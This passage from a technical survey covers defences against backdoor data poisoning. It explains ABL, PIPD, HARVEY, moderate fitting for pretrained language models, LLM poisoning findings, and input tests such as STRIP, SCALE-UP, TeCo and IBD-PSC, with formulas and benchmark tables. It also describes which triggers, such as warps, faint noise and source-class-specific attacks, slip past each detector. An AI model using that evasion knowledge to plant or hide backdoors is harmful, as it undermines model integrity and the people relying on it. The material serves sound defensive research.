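| Zhao and Wressnegger | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100.0% → 11.2% | 93.7% → 88.5% |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | ResNet-34, Tiny ImageNet | 99.9% → 17.0% | 57.0% → 47.2% |

Some complete failures are not visible in the averages. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, ABL had no effect on the blended pattern, which kept an ASR of 99.99%. In the clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, Zhao and Wressnegger found that ABL removed the backdoor but cut the ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 94.3% to 79.4%. Misclassifying every image in the target class would lower accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, so ABL must have reduced accuracy on other classes too.

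Results also differ for WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image. After ABL, its ASR on a ResNet-18 was 2.2% in Chen and colleagues' study and 55.8% in Zhao and Wressnegger's. Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned more of the data (10% rather than 5%), but a higher rate usually makes isolation easier. Another possible cause, which Chen and colleagues mention, is that some attack code adds triggers to a new selection of images in each batch. Nearly every image then carries the trigger at some point, which leaves no fixed set of poisoned samples to isolate. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues created and stored the poisoned dataset before training.

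Besides poor isolation, the unlearning step itself can cause damage. Chen and colleagues gave the same isolated samples to ABL's unlearning step and to their own alternative. With ABL, clean accuracy fell sharply as the ASR fell. A loss has no upper limit, so unlearning can keep changing the network long after the trigger has stopped working. Their alternative raises the loss on a suspected sample only while the network still predicts that sample's label. It removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high.

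### Refining the split

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists several defences that build on ABL's split. Most of them no longer rely on a single ranking by loss. Progressive Isolation of Poisoned Data (PIPD), by Chen and colleagues, uses the ranking only as a starting point. It trains with ABL's modified loss for 200 epochs, then takes the 1% of samples with the lowest loss as probably poisoned and the 20% with the highest loss as probably clean.

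PIPD next looks for channels in the network, the outputs of individual filters, that respond unusually strongly to the suspected samples. It scores each channel by

$$d = \max_{x \in P} f(x) - (\mu + 3\sigma)$$

where $f(x)$ is the channel's response to sample $x$, $P$ is the suspected set, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the response over the probably clean set. It adds up each training sample's responses in the highest-scoring channels and divides the samples into two clusters. The cluster with weaker responses joins the probably clean set, and the process repeats for eight rounds. A larger clean set gives better estimates of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the choice of channels improves.

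After one round, the ASR was still 99.8% for the patch and 98.7% for the blended pattern. After three rounds, both were below 1%. In a comparison over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, PIPD found 99.95% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the clean ones, while ABL found 90.6% and wrongly flagged 1.07%. At those rates, PIPD would wrongly flag about 29 of 47,500 clean images, and ABL about 508.

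PIPD also works with a poor starting set. When Chen and colleagues replaced 80% of the suspected samples with clean ones, it still found at least 99.7% of the poisoned samples in each of five attacks and wrongly flagged at most 0.62% of the clean ones. Using the maximum response helps because a few poisoned samples are enough to make a channel stand out. If the starting set contained no poisoned samples, as when Wu and colleagues ran ABL at 5%, the formula would have no poisoned responses to detect.

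HARVEY, a method by Zhao and Wressnegger, trains a model to be as backdoored as possible. After 20 epochs of ordinary training, it takes the half of the dataset with the lowest loss, which contains a higher share of poison than the full set. It trains a new model on that half and makes it unlearn the other half. The new model is better at recognising the trigger and worse at the real task, so its losses separate poisoned samples from clean ones more clearly. HARVEY then splits the dataset again using these losses and repeats the process.

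By the last round, the model is so biased that it also flags most clean images of the target class. HARVEY uses the first-round model to recover them, then trains a final network on every sample it classifies as clean. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the average attack success rate was 0.85% and clean accuracy was 93.6%, almost the same as without a defence. About a third of the discarded samples were clean, but discarding a few thousand clean images does far less harm than unlearning them.

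Zhao and Wressnegger attribute part of this success to a different loss, reverse cross-entropy. For a sample whose label has probability $p$, it equals

$$C\,(1 - p)$$

where $C$ is a constant. Ordinary cross-entropy is $-\ln p$. Both fall as $p$ rises, so for a given model they rank the samples in exactly the same order. Only the threshold can change the split. HARVEY's threshold is $C/2$, which means $p = 0.5$. In the comparison, the version with cross-entropy used a threshold of 5.0, which means $p = 0.0067$, so it flagged far more samples as poisoned. Clean accuracy under the WaNet attack fell from 93.6% to 84.1%. A cross-entropy threshold of 0.69 would have split the samples exactly as HARVEY does. The practical benefit of the reverse loss is that its fixed range makes a sensible threshold easy to choose.

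Other methods don't need to identify exactly which samples are poisoned. ASD, one of the defences that Chen and colleagues tested, treats half of the dataset as suspect and trains on that half without its labels. It wrongly flagged almost 48% of the clean samples, yet the average clean accuracy was 93.0% and the ASR was 1.7%. Without the attacker's labels, the network can't learn from the poisoned images to connect the trigger with the target class.

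### Pretrained models can learn in the opposite order

A network trained from scratch learns the trigger sooner than the real task, because it starts without the features the task needs. A pretrained model already has many of those features. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on poisoned datasets for classifying film reviews, news and hate speech. The model mainly learned the real task first and the trigger later. A defender who isolated the samples with the lowest early loss would probably have picked clean ones.

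Their defence therefore keeps the model from reaching the later stage by training it for fewer epochs, lowering the learning rate or restricting how much of the model can change. In one test on film reviews with inserted trigger words, a tighter restriction cut the attack success rate from 97.2% to 8.1%, while accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.7%.

The order also varies for text. For news articles rewritten with an unusual sentence structure, training for fewer epochs or at a lower learning rate barely reduced the ASR. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the rewriting changes the articles so much that the trigger is easy to learn. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024) later reported that moderate fitting left an ASR of 11.1% for a BadNets-style attack but 41.9% for Hidden Killer, which also uses sentence structure as its trigger.

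Pretraining can make the losses of poisoned and clean samples harder to tell apart for images too. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) examined confusion training, which makes a model unlearn a small clean set while it learns the suspect data, so that it concentrates on the backdoor. Poisoned and clean samples had clearly different losses when the whole network was trained, but when only the last three layers were trained, many clean samples had losses as low as the poisoned ones. This limitation matters in practice because people often train only the last layers of a pretrained model to save compute.

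ABL's fixed isolation rate is a problem for large language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the success of an attack depends mainly on the number of poisoned samples, not on their share of the data. In its fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5-Turbo, adding clean data hardly changed the ASR. Suppose a dataset of a million samples contains 500 poisoned ones, and that these are enough for the attack to succeed. The lowest-loss 1% then contains 10,000 samples, and at least 95% of them are clean even if the ranking is perfect. Unlearning all 10,000 would mostly damage the model's ordinary abilities.

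Some recent defences for language models also look for traces that backdoors leave in training, but they use measures other than how fast a sample's loss falls. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) tests a finished model by training it on a new, artificial backdoor. The paper reports that a model with an existing backdoor starts with a lower loss on the new one than a clean model does. The test needs a clean model for comparison and does not identify any poisoned samples.

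*GradSentry* (2026) filters individual samples before fine-tuning. For each sample, it computes the gradient, which determines how training on that sample would change the model's weights, and scores how evenly the gradient is spread over its independent directions. Poisoned samples had more evenly spread gradients than clean ones. The method sets its threshold from the distribution of these scores in the dataset, so the defender does not have to guess what share of the data is poisoned.

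## How does STRIP detect triggered images?

STRIP (strong intentional perturbation) tests whether a prediction stays confident when the defender blends other images into the input. If the input is clean, blending usually leaves the model with low confidence. A trigger that works on any image should also work on a blend, so the model should keep predicting the target class with near-certainty. Gao and colleagues, who introduced the test in 2019, detected almost every triggered image in their main experiments. Later benchmarks show that STRIP can catch strong patches but misses many other triggers, including some not designed to evade it.

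### The algorithm

For each incoming image, the defender does the following:

1. Draw $N$ clean images at random from a held-out set and blend each one with a copy of the incoming image.
2. Run the $N$ blended copies through the model and record the probabilities for each.
3. Compute the entropy of each copy's probabilities and average the results.
4. Flag the incoming image as triggered if the average is at or below a boundary.

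If $p_k^{(n)}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$ for copy $n$, the score is

$$H = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{(n)} \log_2 p_k^{(n)} \right)$$

The defender sets the boundary using only clean images, by computing $H$ for many of them, fitting a normal distribution to the scores, and picking a tolerable false rejection rate (FRR). For an FRR of 1%, the boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30, which puts the boundary at about 0.27, close to the 0.28 that Gao and colleagues report.

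Each model gets its own boundary, so the defender doesn't need to train any reference models.

### A small example

This example uses a model with three classes (bird, ship and cat), a boundary of 0.28 and only three blended copies per image. The table lists the class probabilities in that order. The backdoor's target class is cat.

| Incoming image | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Average of the three entropies | Entropy of the average prediction |
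|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean bird | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| Bird with the trigger | 0.01, 0, 0.99 | 0.01, 0, 0.99 | 0.01, 0, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Clean bird, confident but inconsistent model | 0.99, 0.01, 0 | 0, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0, 0.99 | 0.08 | 1.58 |

For the clean bird, the copies have entropies of 1.30, 1.00 and 0.47 bits. Their average of 0.92 is well above the boundary, so the image passes. The triggered bird scores 0.08, and STRIP flags it.

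STRIP also flags the bird in the last row, although the model predicted a different class for every copy. The formula measures how unsure the model is about each copy separately, without comparing predictions across copies. Gao and colleagues, however, describe the test as measuring the randomness of the predicted classes.

The defender could include disagreement between copies by averaging the probabilities before taking the entropy, as in the last column. This value is never lower than STRIP's score, and the difference measures how much the copies disagree. In the last row, almost all of the 1.58 bits comes from disagreement.

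One advantage of STRIP's version is that it tolerates a trigger that sometimes fails. Suppose the model confidently predicts the target class for 90 of 100 copies and, for the other 10, confidently predicts classes spread evenly over the remaining nine. STRIP's score stays near zero, while the entropy of the average prediction is about 0.79 bits.

### Why blended clean images usually score high

A blend of two images contains evidence for two classes, each at reduced strength. In a linear classifier, the logits of an equal blend are the average of the two images' logits. Suppose every clean image gives its own class a logit of 5 and the other classes 0. An equal blend of a bird and a ship gives both classes 2.5. If cat is the only other class, its logit is 0 and the entropy of the predicted probabilities is 1.20 bits.

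If a trigger raises the cat logit by 10, cat leads by 5 on the bird alone and has a probability of 0.993. Blending the triggered bird with the ship gives logits of 5 for cat and 2.5 for each of the others, so the probability of cat falls to 0.86 and the entropy is 0.73 bits. This is lower than for the clean bird, but not by enough for a reliable test. STRIP is therefore reliable only when the trigger is much stronger than it needs to be to change the label.

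Real triggers can be that strong. For a small patch on CIFAR-10, the highest entropy score among 2,000 triggered images was 7.74 × 10⁻⁹ bits. If one rival class held all the remaining probability, that entropy would correspond to a margin of about 22, even after blending.

Clean blends don't always leave the model so uncertain. The average clean score was about 1 bit on CIFAR-10, equivalent to roughly a 60–40 split between two classes. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, it was under 0.2 bits, or roughly a 97–3 split. When Gao and colleagues blended an 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the predicted digits varied widely. The low MNIST average suggests that the network is often confident about each such blend. If so, much of the difference between clean and triggered digits is in how the predictions vary from blend to blend, which the formula doesn't measure.

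### The original experiments

Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each combination of dataset and trigger, with $N = 100$. The last three columns give the false acceptance rate (FAR):

| Dataset and trigger | Mean clean score | Boundary at 1% FRR | FAR at 2% FRR | FAR at 1% FRR | FAR at 0.5% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nine-pixel square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.1% | 1.85% | – |
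| MNIST, image-sized heart | 0.189 | 0.024 | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB), small trigger | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives an overall FAR below 1% at an FRR of 1%, but the square trigger on MNIST had a FAR of 1.85%. The overall figure seems to be an average, since a comparison with other defences puts it at 0.46%, which is the average of 1.85% and three FARs of 0%. To get the square trigger's FAR below 1%, the defender had to accept an FRR of 3%, which gave a FAR of 0.75%.

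On CIFAR-10, the scores of clean and triggered images did not overlap. With the small trigger, the lowest clean score was 0.029, far above the highest triggered score. With the large trigger, the lowest clean score was 0.092 and the highest triggered score was 0.005. Any boundary inside the gap gives an FRR and FAR of zero on the tested images. However, a defender without triggered images can't tell where the gap begins, so they would still choose an FRR such as 1% and reject that share of clean inputs. Finding no misses among 2,000 triggered images is also compatible with a true FAR of up to about 0.15%.

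Detection was also better in deeper networks. The MNIST classifier had two convolutional layers. With an eight-layer network, the FAR for the square fell to 0% at an FRR of 1%. On CIFAR-10, a shallow network with 70% accuracy had a FAR of 0.6% at the same FRR, while the deeper network had a FAR of 0%. Gao and colleagues suggest that a deeper network memorises the trigger more strongly and is more sensitive to blending when the image is clean.

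Among ten triggered images that STRIP let through on the shallow CIFAR-10 network, the network assigned only four to the target class. The trigger failed on the other six, three of which the network classified correctly. The false acceptance rate (FAR) overstates the danger because it includes triggered images that the network doesn't assign to the attacker's target class.

STRIP held up against several other variants on CIFAR-10. When the small trigger was 90% transparent, the FAR was 0.1% at an FRR of 0.5%. Ten triggers for ten different target classes gave a FAR of 0.1% in the worst case, and ten triggers for the same class gave none. A cartoon image blended over the whole picture at 70% transparency also produced no errors, but only just, with a lowest clean score of 0.0035 and a highest triggered score of 0.0024. (The researchers also tried an attack that deliberately raises the entropy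 of blended triggered images.)

### The cost of each check

A hundred copies per input means a hundred extra predictions, so the defender wants the smallest number of copies, $N$, that works. The score is an average over randomly drawn images, and with few copies it depends heavily on which images are drawn. Gao and colleagues suggest increasing $N$ until the standard deviation of the clean inputs' scores stops falling noticeably. The remaining spread comes mostly from real differences between the inputs.

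For traffic signs, 10 copies were enough to separate the 2,000 clean images from the 2,000 triggered ones. Creating the copies took 0.1 milliseconds and running them through a 20-layer ResNet took 6.0 milliseconds. An ordinary prediction took 4.6 milliseconds, so the check took 1.32 times as long. Running the two one after the other would take about 2.3 times as long as the prediction alone. Ten copies took much less time than ten separate predictions would because the hardware processes the copies together.

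### Results on newer benchmarks

STRIP does much worse in recent comparisons, and its results vary widely between attacks. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used it to look for poisoned training samples in CIFAR-10. Every attack in that comparison had an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on incoming images and reported the AUROC, the probability that STRIP rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect test scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

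| Attack | Trigger | Poisoned samples found (Lin) | Clean samples flagged (Lin) | AUROC, CIFAR-10 (Le) | AUROC, GTSRB (Le) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 98.5% | 10.3% | 0.641 | 0.953 |
| Blend | Faint second image | 84.4% | 15.6% | 0.739 | 0.915 |
| Trojan | Pattern that excites chosen neurons | 33.1% | 11.0% | 0.712 | 0.747 |
| IAD | Pattern that varies by image | – | – | 0.987 | 0.998 |
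| WaNet | Slight warp | 13.3% | 29.9% | 0.456 | 0.456 |
| SIG | Sine wave, clean-label | 94.3% | 22.1% | – | – |
| Narcissus | Optimised noise, clean-label | 0.0% | 0.8% | – | – |
| TaCT | Works only on chosen source classes | – | – | 0.460 | 0.425 |
| SSDT | Source-specific and varies by image | – | – | 0.492 | 0.511 |

The 98.5% for BadNets looks similar to the original results, but it came with ten times as many false alarms as Gao and colleagues usually allowed. Later benchmarks often run STRIP with looser settings. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024), for example, used 10 copies and allowed an FRR of 10%.

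STRIP's results also vary for the same attack. In Le and colleagues' test, its AUROC against BadNets on CIFAR-10 was only 0.641, even though the attack's ASR was 100%. *NCCR* (2025) reports a score of 0.988 for STRIP on the same attack and dataset, using a deeper ResNet. A trigger with a perfect ASR on ordinary images may still fail when those images are blended. The patch's size and strength, and how the researchers blended the images, could explain the difference.

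The result for IAD is consistent with how STRIP works. STRIP only needs the trigger on a given image to keep working when other images are blended in, and a conspicuous pattern can do that even if the next image carries a different one.

### Triggers that work only on chosen source classes

An attacker can make a backdoor depend on the image's class as well as the trigger. They stamp the trigger on training images from chosen source classes and relabel those images as the target class. They also stamp it on images from other classes but keep the correct labels. The network then learns to predict the target only when the trigger appears on an image from a source class. Without the correctly labelled stamped images, it would learn to respond to the trigger on any image.

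Blending can prevent the second condition from being met. If the trigger works only on airplanes, a stamped airplane blended with a frog may no longer look enough like an airplane to activate the backdoor. The predictions for the blended copies then vary about as much as they do for a clean image.

Gao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with seven source classes and "horse" as the target. The ASR was 98.2% on the source classes, but 19.7% on ships and 12.4% on trucks. The entropy distributions of triggered and clean images still differed visibly, but a defender would need triggered images to find a suitable boundary. The researchers therefore concluded that STRIP is not effective against such attacks, which they had excluded from their threat model.

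A rough calculation shows that triggered images are harder to detect when the backdoor has fewer source classes. Suppose the backdoor activates only in copies blended with an image from a source class, and the other copies are as uncertain as clean blends, at 0.97 bits. With seven source classes out of ten, 70% of the copies have almost no entropy and the average is 0.29 bits, just above the boundary of 0.28. With one source class, 10% of the copies have almost no entropy and the average is 0.87 bits, only a third of a standard deviation below the clean mean.

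This fits the near-chance results for TaCT and SSDT, which target one or a few source classes. Their attack success rates on CIFAR-10 were 99.8% and 97.1%, so the attacker loses little except the ability to use the trigger on every image. This kind of attack requires correctly labelled images from other classes, and Gao and colleagues point out that a participant in federated learning may not control any.

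### The choice of blend

The weights in the blend determine how much of the trigger remains. Averaging a white trigger pixel (brightness 255) equally with a pixel of brightness 55 gives 155, so the trigger loses much of its contrast. Adding the two at full strength and capping the result at 255 leaves the pixel white. For a black trigger pixel blended with the same pixel, the average is about 28 and the capped sum is 55, so adding at full strength preserves white patches better than black ones.

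The earlier linear example also shows what happens as the weight changes. The bird, the ship and the trigger have the same logits as before, and the two weights add up to 1:

| Weight of incoming image | Entropy with trigger | Entropy without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.14 bits | 0.40 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.73 bits | 1.20 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.76 bits | 0.40 bits |

At a weight of 0.8, the clean bird is still easy to recognise, so its entropy is low too. At 0.2, the order reverses, and the triggered image has the higher entropy. The ship now dominates the blend, and the trigger is too weak to determine the prediction but strong enough to lower the model's confidence in the ship class. A trigger four times as strong would determine the prediction at all three weights. The defender doesn't know how strong the trigger is and has no triggered images to tune the weights on.

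### Faint, warped and clean-label triggers

Blending an image with another may disable a faint trigger at any reasonable weight. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, computed a separate perturbation for each image, changing no pixel by more than 5% of its range. They found similar entropies for clean and triggered images on all four datasets tested. The attack also works partly by adding natural features of the target class, which blending can mask as easily as any other feature.

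Transparency alone doesn't determine how strongly a network responds to a trigger. Gao and colleagues still caught a 90% transparent trigger, which the network could learn very thoroughly because it was the same in every image. Its highest score was 0.62 bits, compared with 0.02 at 80% transparency, so the test was already starting to weaken.

Warps cause a different problem, because laying an unwarped image on top obscures the slight displacements that the network has learned to recognise. *BeniFul* (2024) explains that patches and blended patterns withstand heavy blending because they are unrelated to the features of the image, whereas WaNet's trigger is a transformation of the image itself. In both benchmarks, STRIP rated WaNet's images as less suspicious than clean ones. This may be because the warp disturbs the prediction without controlling it, as in the reversal in the linear example.

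Clean-label triggers are often weak too, but STRIP's results on them vary. STRIP detected none of the Narcissus samples. It detected 94.3% of the SIG samples, but also flagged 22.1% of the clean samples. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) selects which images to poison in a SIG attack instead of choosing them at random, and found similar entropies for clean and triggered images. *NCCR* reports a score of only 0.645 for STRIP against SIG on CIFAR-10.

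### When clean scores are not normally distributed

A normal distribution fitted to clean images' entropy scores can put the detection boundary below zero, because the distribution has no lower limit, while entropy can't be negative. This happened for the square trigger on MNIST at an FRR of 0.05%, so STRIP could not have flagged any image with that boundary. The problem is worst when clean scores are low and the defender wants few false alarms.

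A defender can set the boundary without assuming a shape for the distribution by ranking the clean scores and using a low percentile. With 1,000 clean images, the tenth-lowest score gives an FRR of about 1%. This method needs enough data, because with fewer than 99 clean images, even the lowest score gives an expected FRR above 1%.

Ranking doesn't help if clean and triggered scores overlap, and unbalanced training data can cause exactly that. Lin and colleagues repeated their BadNets test with nine small classes and one large one, which was the target:

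| Size of largest class relative to smallest | Poisoned samples found | Clean samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| 10 | 63.4% | 19.7% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| 200 | 18.6% | 20.1% |

At the highest ratio, STRIP flagged clean samples slightly more often than poisoned ones. Lin and colleagues explain that clean samples from small classes can naturally have low entropy. This may be because the network tends to predict the large class for ambiguous inputs, so blending pushes many clean images towards the same confident prediction that the trigger produces.

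### Newer architectures and other tasks

Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, don't seem to change the basic pattern. *PASTA* (2026) attacked them with a faint trigger, and the entropies of clean and triggered images largely overlapped. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) still found a clear separation for strong triggers. The trigger's strength probably matters more than the architecture.

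The same split between strong and subtle triggers appears in AI agents that operate apps by looking at the screen. *IDEA* (2026) set STRIP's boundary using 1,000 clean steps and a target FRR of 1%. On new data the FRR was 1.1%, and STRIP detected 93.7% of the steps with a patch trigger. It detected at most 16.9% of the steps with any other kind of trigger.

Sound can be mixed much as images can. *STEP* (2026) found that STRIP detected two kinds of added sound almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.9997 for a sine tone and 1.0 for natural sounds. (For text, the defender has to change words instead of blending.)

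STRIP is harder to adapt when a model produces more than one label per image. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) computed a separate entropy for each pixel in models that label every part of a scene, and found heavy overlap between 250 clean and 250 triggered images. Baek, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Event Burst Trigger*, adapted the test to an object detector by replacing entropy with the average confidence over 50 equal blends, and the AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.55. Their backdoor slows the detector by making it propose thousands of false objects, most of which it later discards, so the test has no change of label to detect.

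Models that write captions or answer questions in free text don't have a fixed set of classes. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, give this as a reason to look for triggers inside the model instead of in its predictions. They examine how a vision transformer distributes its attention over the image, which takes only one pass per input.

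## Which other perturbations separate triggered images from clean ones?

Brightening an image (SCALE-UP), amplifying some of a network's parameters (IBD-PSC) and switching off neurons at random (PSBD) can all separate triggered images from clean ones. As with blending in STRIP, each tends to change the prediction for a clean image but not for a triggered one. TeCo applies ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise, and treats a prediction as suspicious if it withstands some of them much better than others. These tests catch several triggers that STRIP misses. However, SCALE-UP, TeCo and IBD-PSC each do poorly against some attacks, and PSBD wrongly flags many clean samples.

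| Test | What the defender changes | Sign of a trigger | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP | Pixel values | The label stays the same | Predicted labels, and ideally a few clean images per class |
| TeCo | The image, through common corruptions | The label survives some corruptions much longer than others | Predicted labels |
| IBD-PSC | Batch-normalisation parameters | Confidence in the original label stays high | The network's parameters and about 100 clean images |
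| PSBD | Which neurons are active | Confidence in the original label stays high | The training set, the means to train a network and some unlabelled clean images |

PSBD screens training samples. The other three check the inputs to a deployed model.

### Multiplying the pixel values

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, started from an earlier finding that a brighter trigger works at least as well as the original. Because a defender doesn't know where the trigger is, Guo and colleagues brightened the whole image. They tested CIFAR-10 networks backdoored with either a patch trigger or a faint trigger that varied by image. As the images got brighter, average confidence in the originally predicted label fell for clean images but stayed fairly stable for triggered ones. In a network without a backdoor, it fell for both.

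The test multiplies all pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and cuts off any result above the maximum. Its score is the share of these copies that keep the original label:

$$\text{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{n \in S} \mathbb{1}\left[f(n \cdot x) = f(x)\right], \quad S = \{3, 5, 7, 9, 11\}$$

An image that keeps its label in four of the five copies scores 0.8. The defender flags images that score above a threshold. Five copies give six possible scores, so the defender can adjust the false rejection rate (FRR) only in coarse steps.

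Guo and colleagues also offer a theorem that treats the network as a kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between an input and the training samples. As the number of poisoned samples approaches the number of clean ones, this model assigns every brightened triggered image to the target class. This requires a poisoning rate near 50%, far above the rates in most attacks. They extend the conclusion to networks that overfit the poisoned samples, which is plausible but goes beyond the theorem.

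The cut-off at the maximum causes two problems in practice. At a factor of 3, every pixel brighter than a third of the maximum turns white. At a factor of 11, so does every pixel above 23 on the usual scale of 255. A white patch on a light background disappears because its surroundings turn white too, which leads to missed triggers. Brightening also leaves a clean image made mostly of black and white pixels almost unchanged, which leads to false alarms. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) identify both problems in *IBD-PSC*.

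Some classes also withstand brightening better than others. If the defender has clean images, SCALE-UP adjusts each score using the mean and standard deviation of clean scores in the predicted class. This cannot help distinguish a triggered image from a clean image of the target class, because the network predicts the same label for both and they get the same adjustment.

### Comparing one corruption with another

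TeCo, a test from 2023, applies many kinds of corruption to an image, each at increasing severity. For each kind, it records the severity at which the predicted label first changes. Its score is the standard deviation of these severities, and a high score suggests a trigger.

Suppose the labels of two images first change at these severities:

| Image | Noise | Blur | Brightness | JPEG compression | Average | Standard deviation |
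|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.25 | 0.43 |
| Triggered | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.25 | 1.79 |

The two predictions are equally stable on average, so a test of overall stability would not separate them. TeCo would separate them because noise and compression quickly destroy this trigger, while blur and brightening barely affect it. A trigger that withstood every corruption equally well would get a low TeCo score, although SCALE-UP or STRIP might detect it.

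The idea works well against several triggers that blending fails to detect. In tests by Hou and colleagues on CIFAR-10, TeCo had an AUROC of 0.923 against WaNet's warps, versus 0.469 for STRIP. Its AUROC was 1.000 when WaNet's poisoning rate was only 1% and the attack success rate (ASR) was 28.6%, though this test excluded triggered images that failed to activate the backdoor. TeCo did poorly against the blended pattern, with an AUROC of 0.675, and it takes much longer to run than IBD-PSC.

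### Amplifying batch-normalisation parameters

Pixel values have a maximum, but a network's parameters do not. IBD-PSC therefore leaves the image alone and changes the network. It uses the batch-normalisation layers, which most image networks contain. Such a layer standardises each feature $a$ with a stored mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then rescales it with two learned parameters:

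$$b = \gamma\,\frac{a - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The defender prepares the test once for each network:

1. Multiply $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 in the last layer, then in the last two, and so on, until the altered network misclassifies more than 60% of the 100 clean images. Call the number of altered layers $k$.
2. Make four more copies of the network, with $k+1$ to $k+4$ layers altered.

For each incoming image, the defender notes the label that the original network predicts. The score is the average probability that the five altered copies give this label, and the defender flags the image if the score is above 0.9.

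An image passes as clean if its predicted label changes in even one of the five copies. A class that is no longer the top prediction in one copy has a probability of at most 0.5 there, so its average is at most 0.9 even if the other four copies give it a probability of 1. This keeps false alarms low, but the method detects a trigger only if it controls the prediction in all five copies.

Hou and colleagues explain the method by modelling each class's features as a bell curve. They argue that the target class must have the widest curve, because the trigger has to move images from every other class into that class. Far from the centre, the widest curve is always the highest, so strong enough amplification moves any image into the target class.

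A toy version has one feature and two equally common classes. Ships have feature values around 4, with a standard deviation of 1. The target class has values around 0, with a standard deviation of 2. A clean ship starts at 4, a triggered ship at −4 and a clean image of the target class at 1. Each row multiplies the feature by another 1.5, and the table gives the probability of the label that the network originally predicted:

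| Total amplification | Clean ship | Triggered ship | Clean image of target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original network) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2.25 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 3.4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 5.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 7.6 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Average of the five amplified rows | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The clean ship moves out of the narrow ship region and into the target class, so the classifier no longer labels it a ship. The triggered ship is already in the target class and moves deeper into it. In this example, only the triggered ship scores above 0.9.

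The measured behaviour on CIFAR-10 was similar. When the trigger was a patch, a warp or a 16-degree rotation, average confidence in the original label fell steadily for clean images as more layers were amplified, but hardly changed for triggered images. In a clean network, confidence fell at almost the same rate for both kinds of image.

According to the theorem, amplifying any one layer enough will send every image to the target class. Hou and colleagues amplified one layer at a time and found layers where this did not happen. With an attack that weakens the link between a patch and the target class, multiplying one layer's parameters by 100,000 moved only 0.44% of clean images to the target class. The bell-curve assumption evidently doesn't hold everywhere in a real network.

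They therefore spread a small amplification over several layers. The number of layers matters because too much amplification also disrupts triggered images. When they amplified every layer, the AUROC against Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack dropped from 0.980 to 0.224.

**Results.** With its standard settings, IBD-PSC was the most consistent of the four tests that Hou and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC:

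| Attack | Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 0.931 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Blend | Faint second image | 0.453 | 0.644 | 0.675 | 0.998 |
| IAD | Pattern that varies by image | 0.962 | 0.967 | 0.909 | 0.983 |
| WaNet | Slight warp | 0.469 | 0.672 | 0.923 | 0.984 |
| ISSBA | Faint noise that varies by image | 0.364 | 0.942 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
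| BATT | Rotation | 0.449 | 0.959 | 0.914 | 0.999 |
| TaCT | Works only on chosen source classes | 0.431 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| Narcissus | Optimised noise, clean-label | 0.952 | 0.673 | 0.927 | 0.939 |

The paper reports an average of 0.731 for SCALE-UP across the first six attacks and a patch that varies in position and appearance, but the seven individual scores average 0.874, slightly above TeCo's 0.867. SCALE-UP was less reliable on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where its AUROC against IAD was 0.322, well below chance. IBD-PSC's lowest score on that dataset was 0.967.

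Unlike blending, IBD-PSC leaves the image intact, so it does not hide the source class that TaCT requires.

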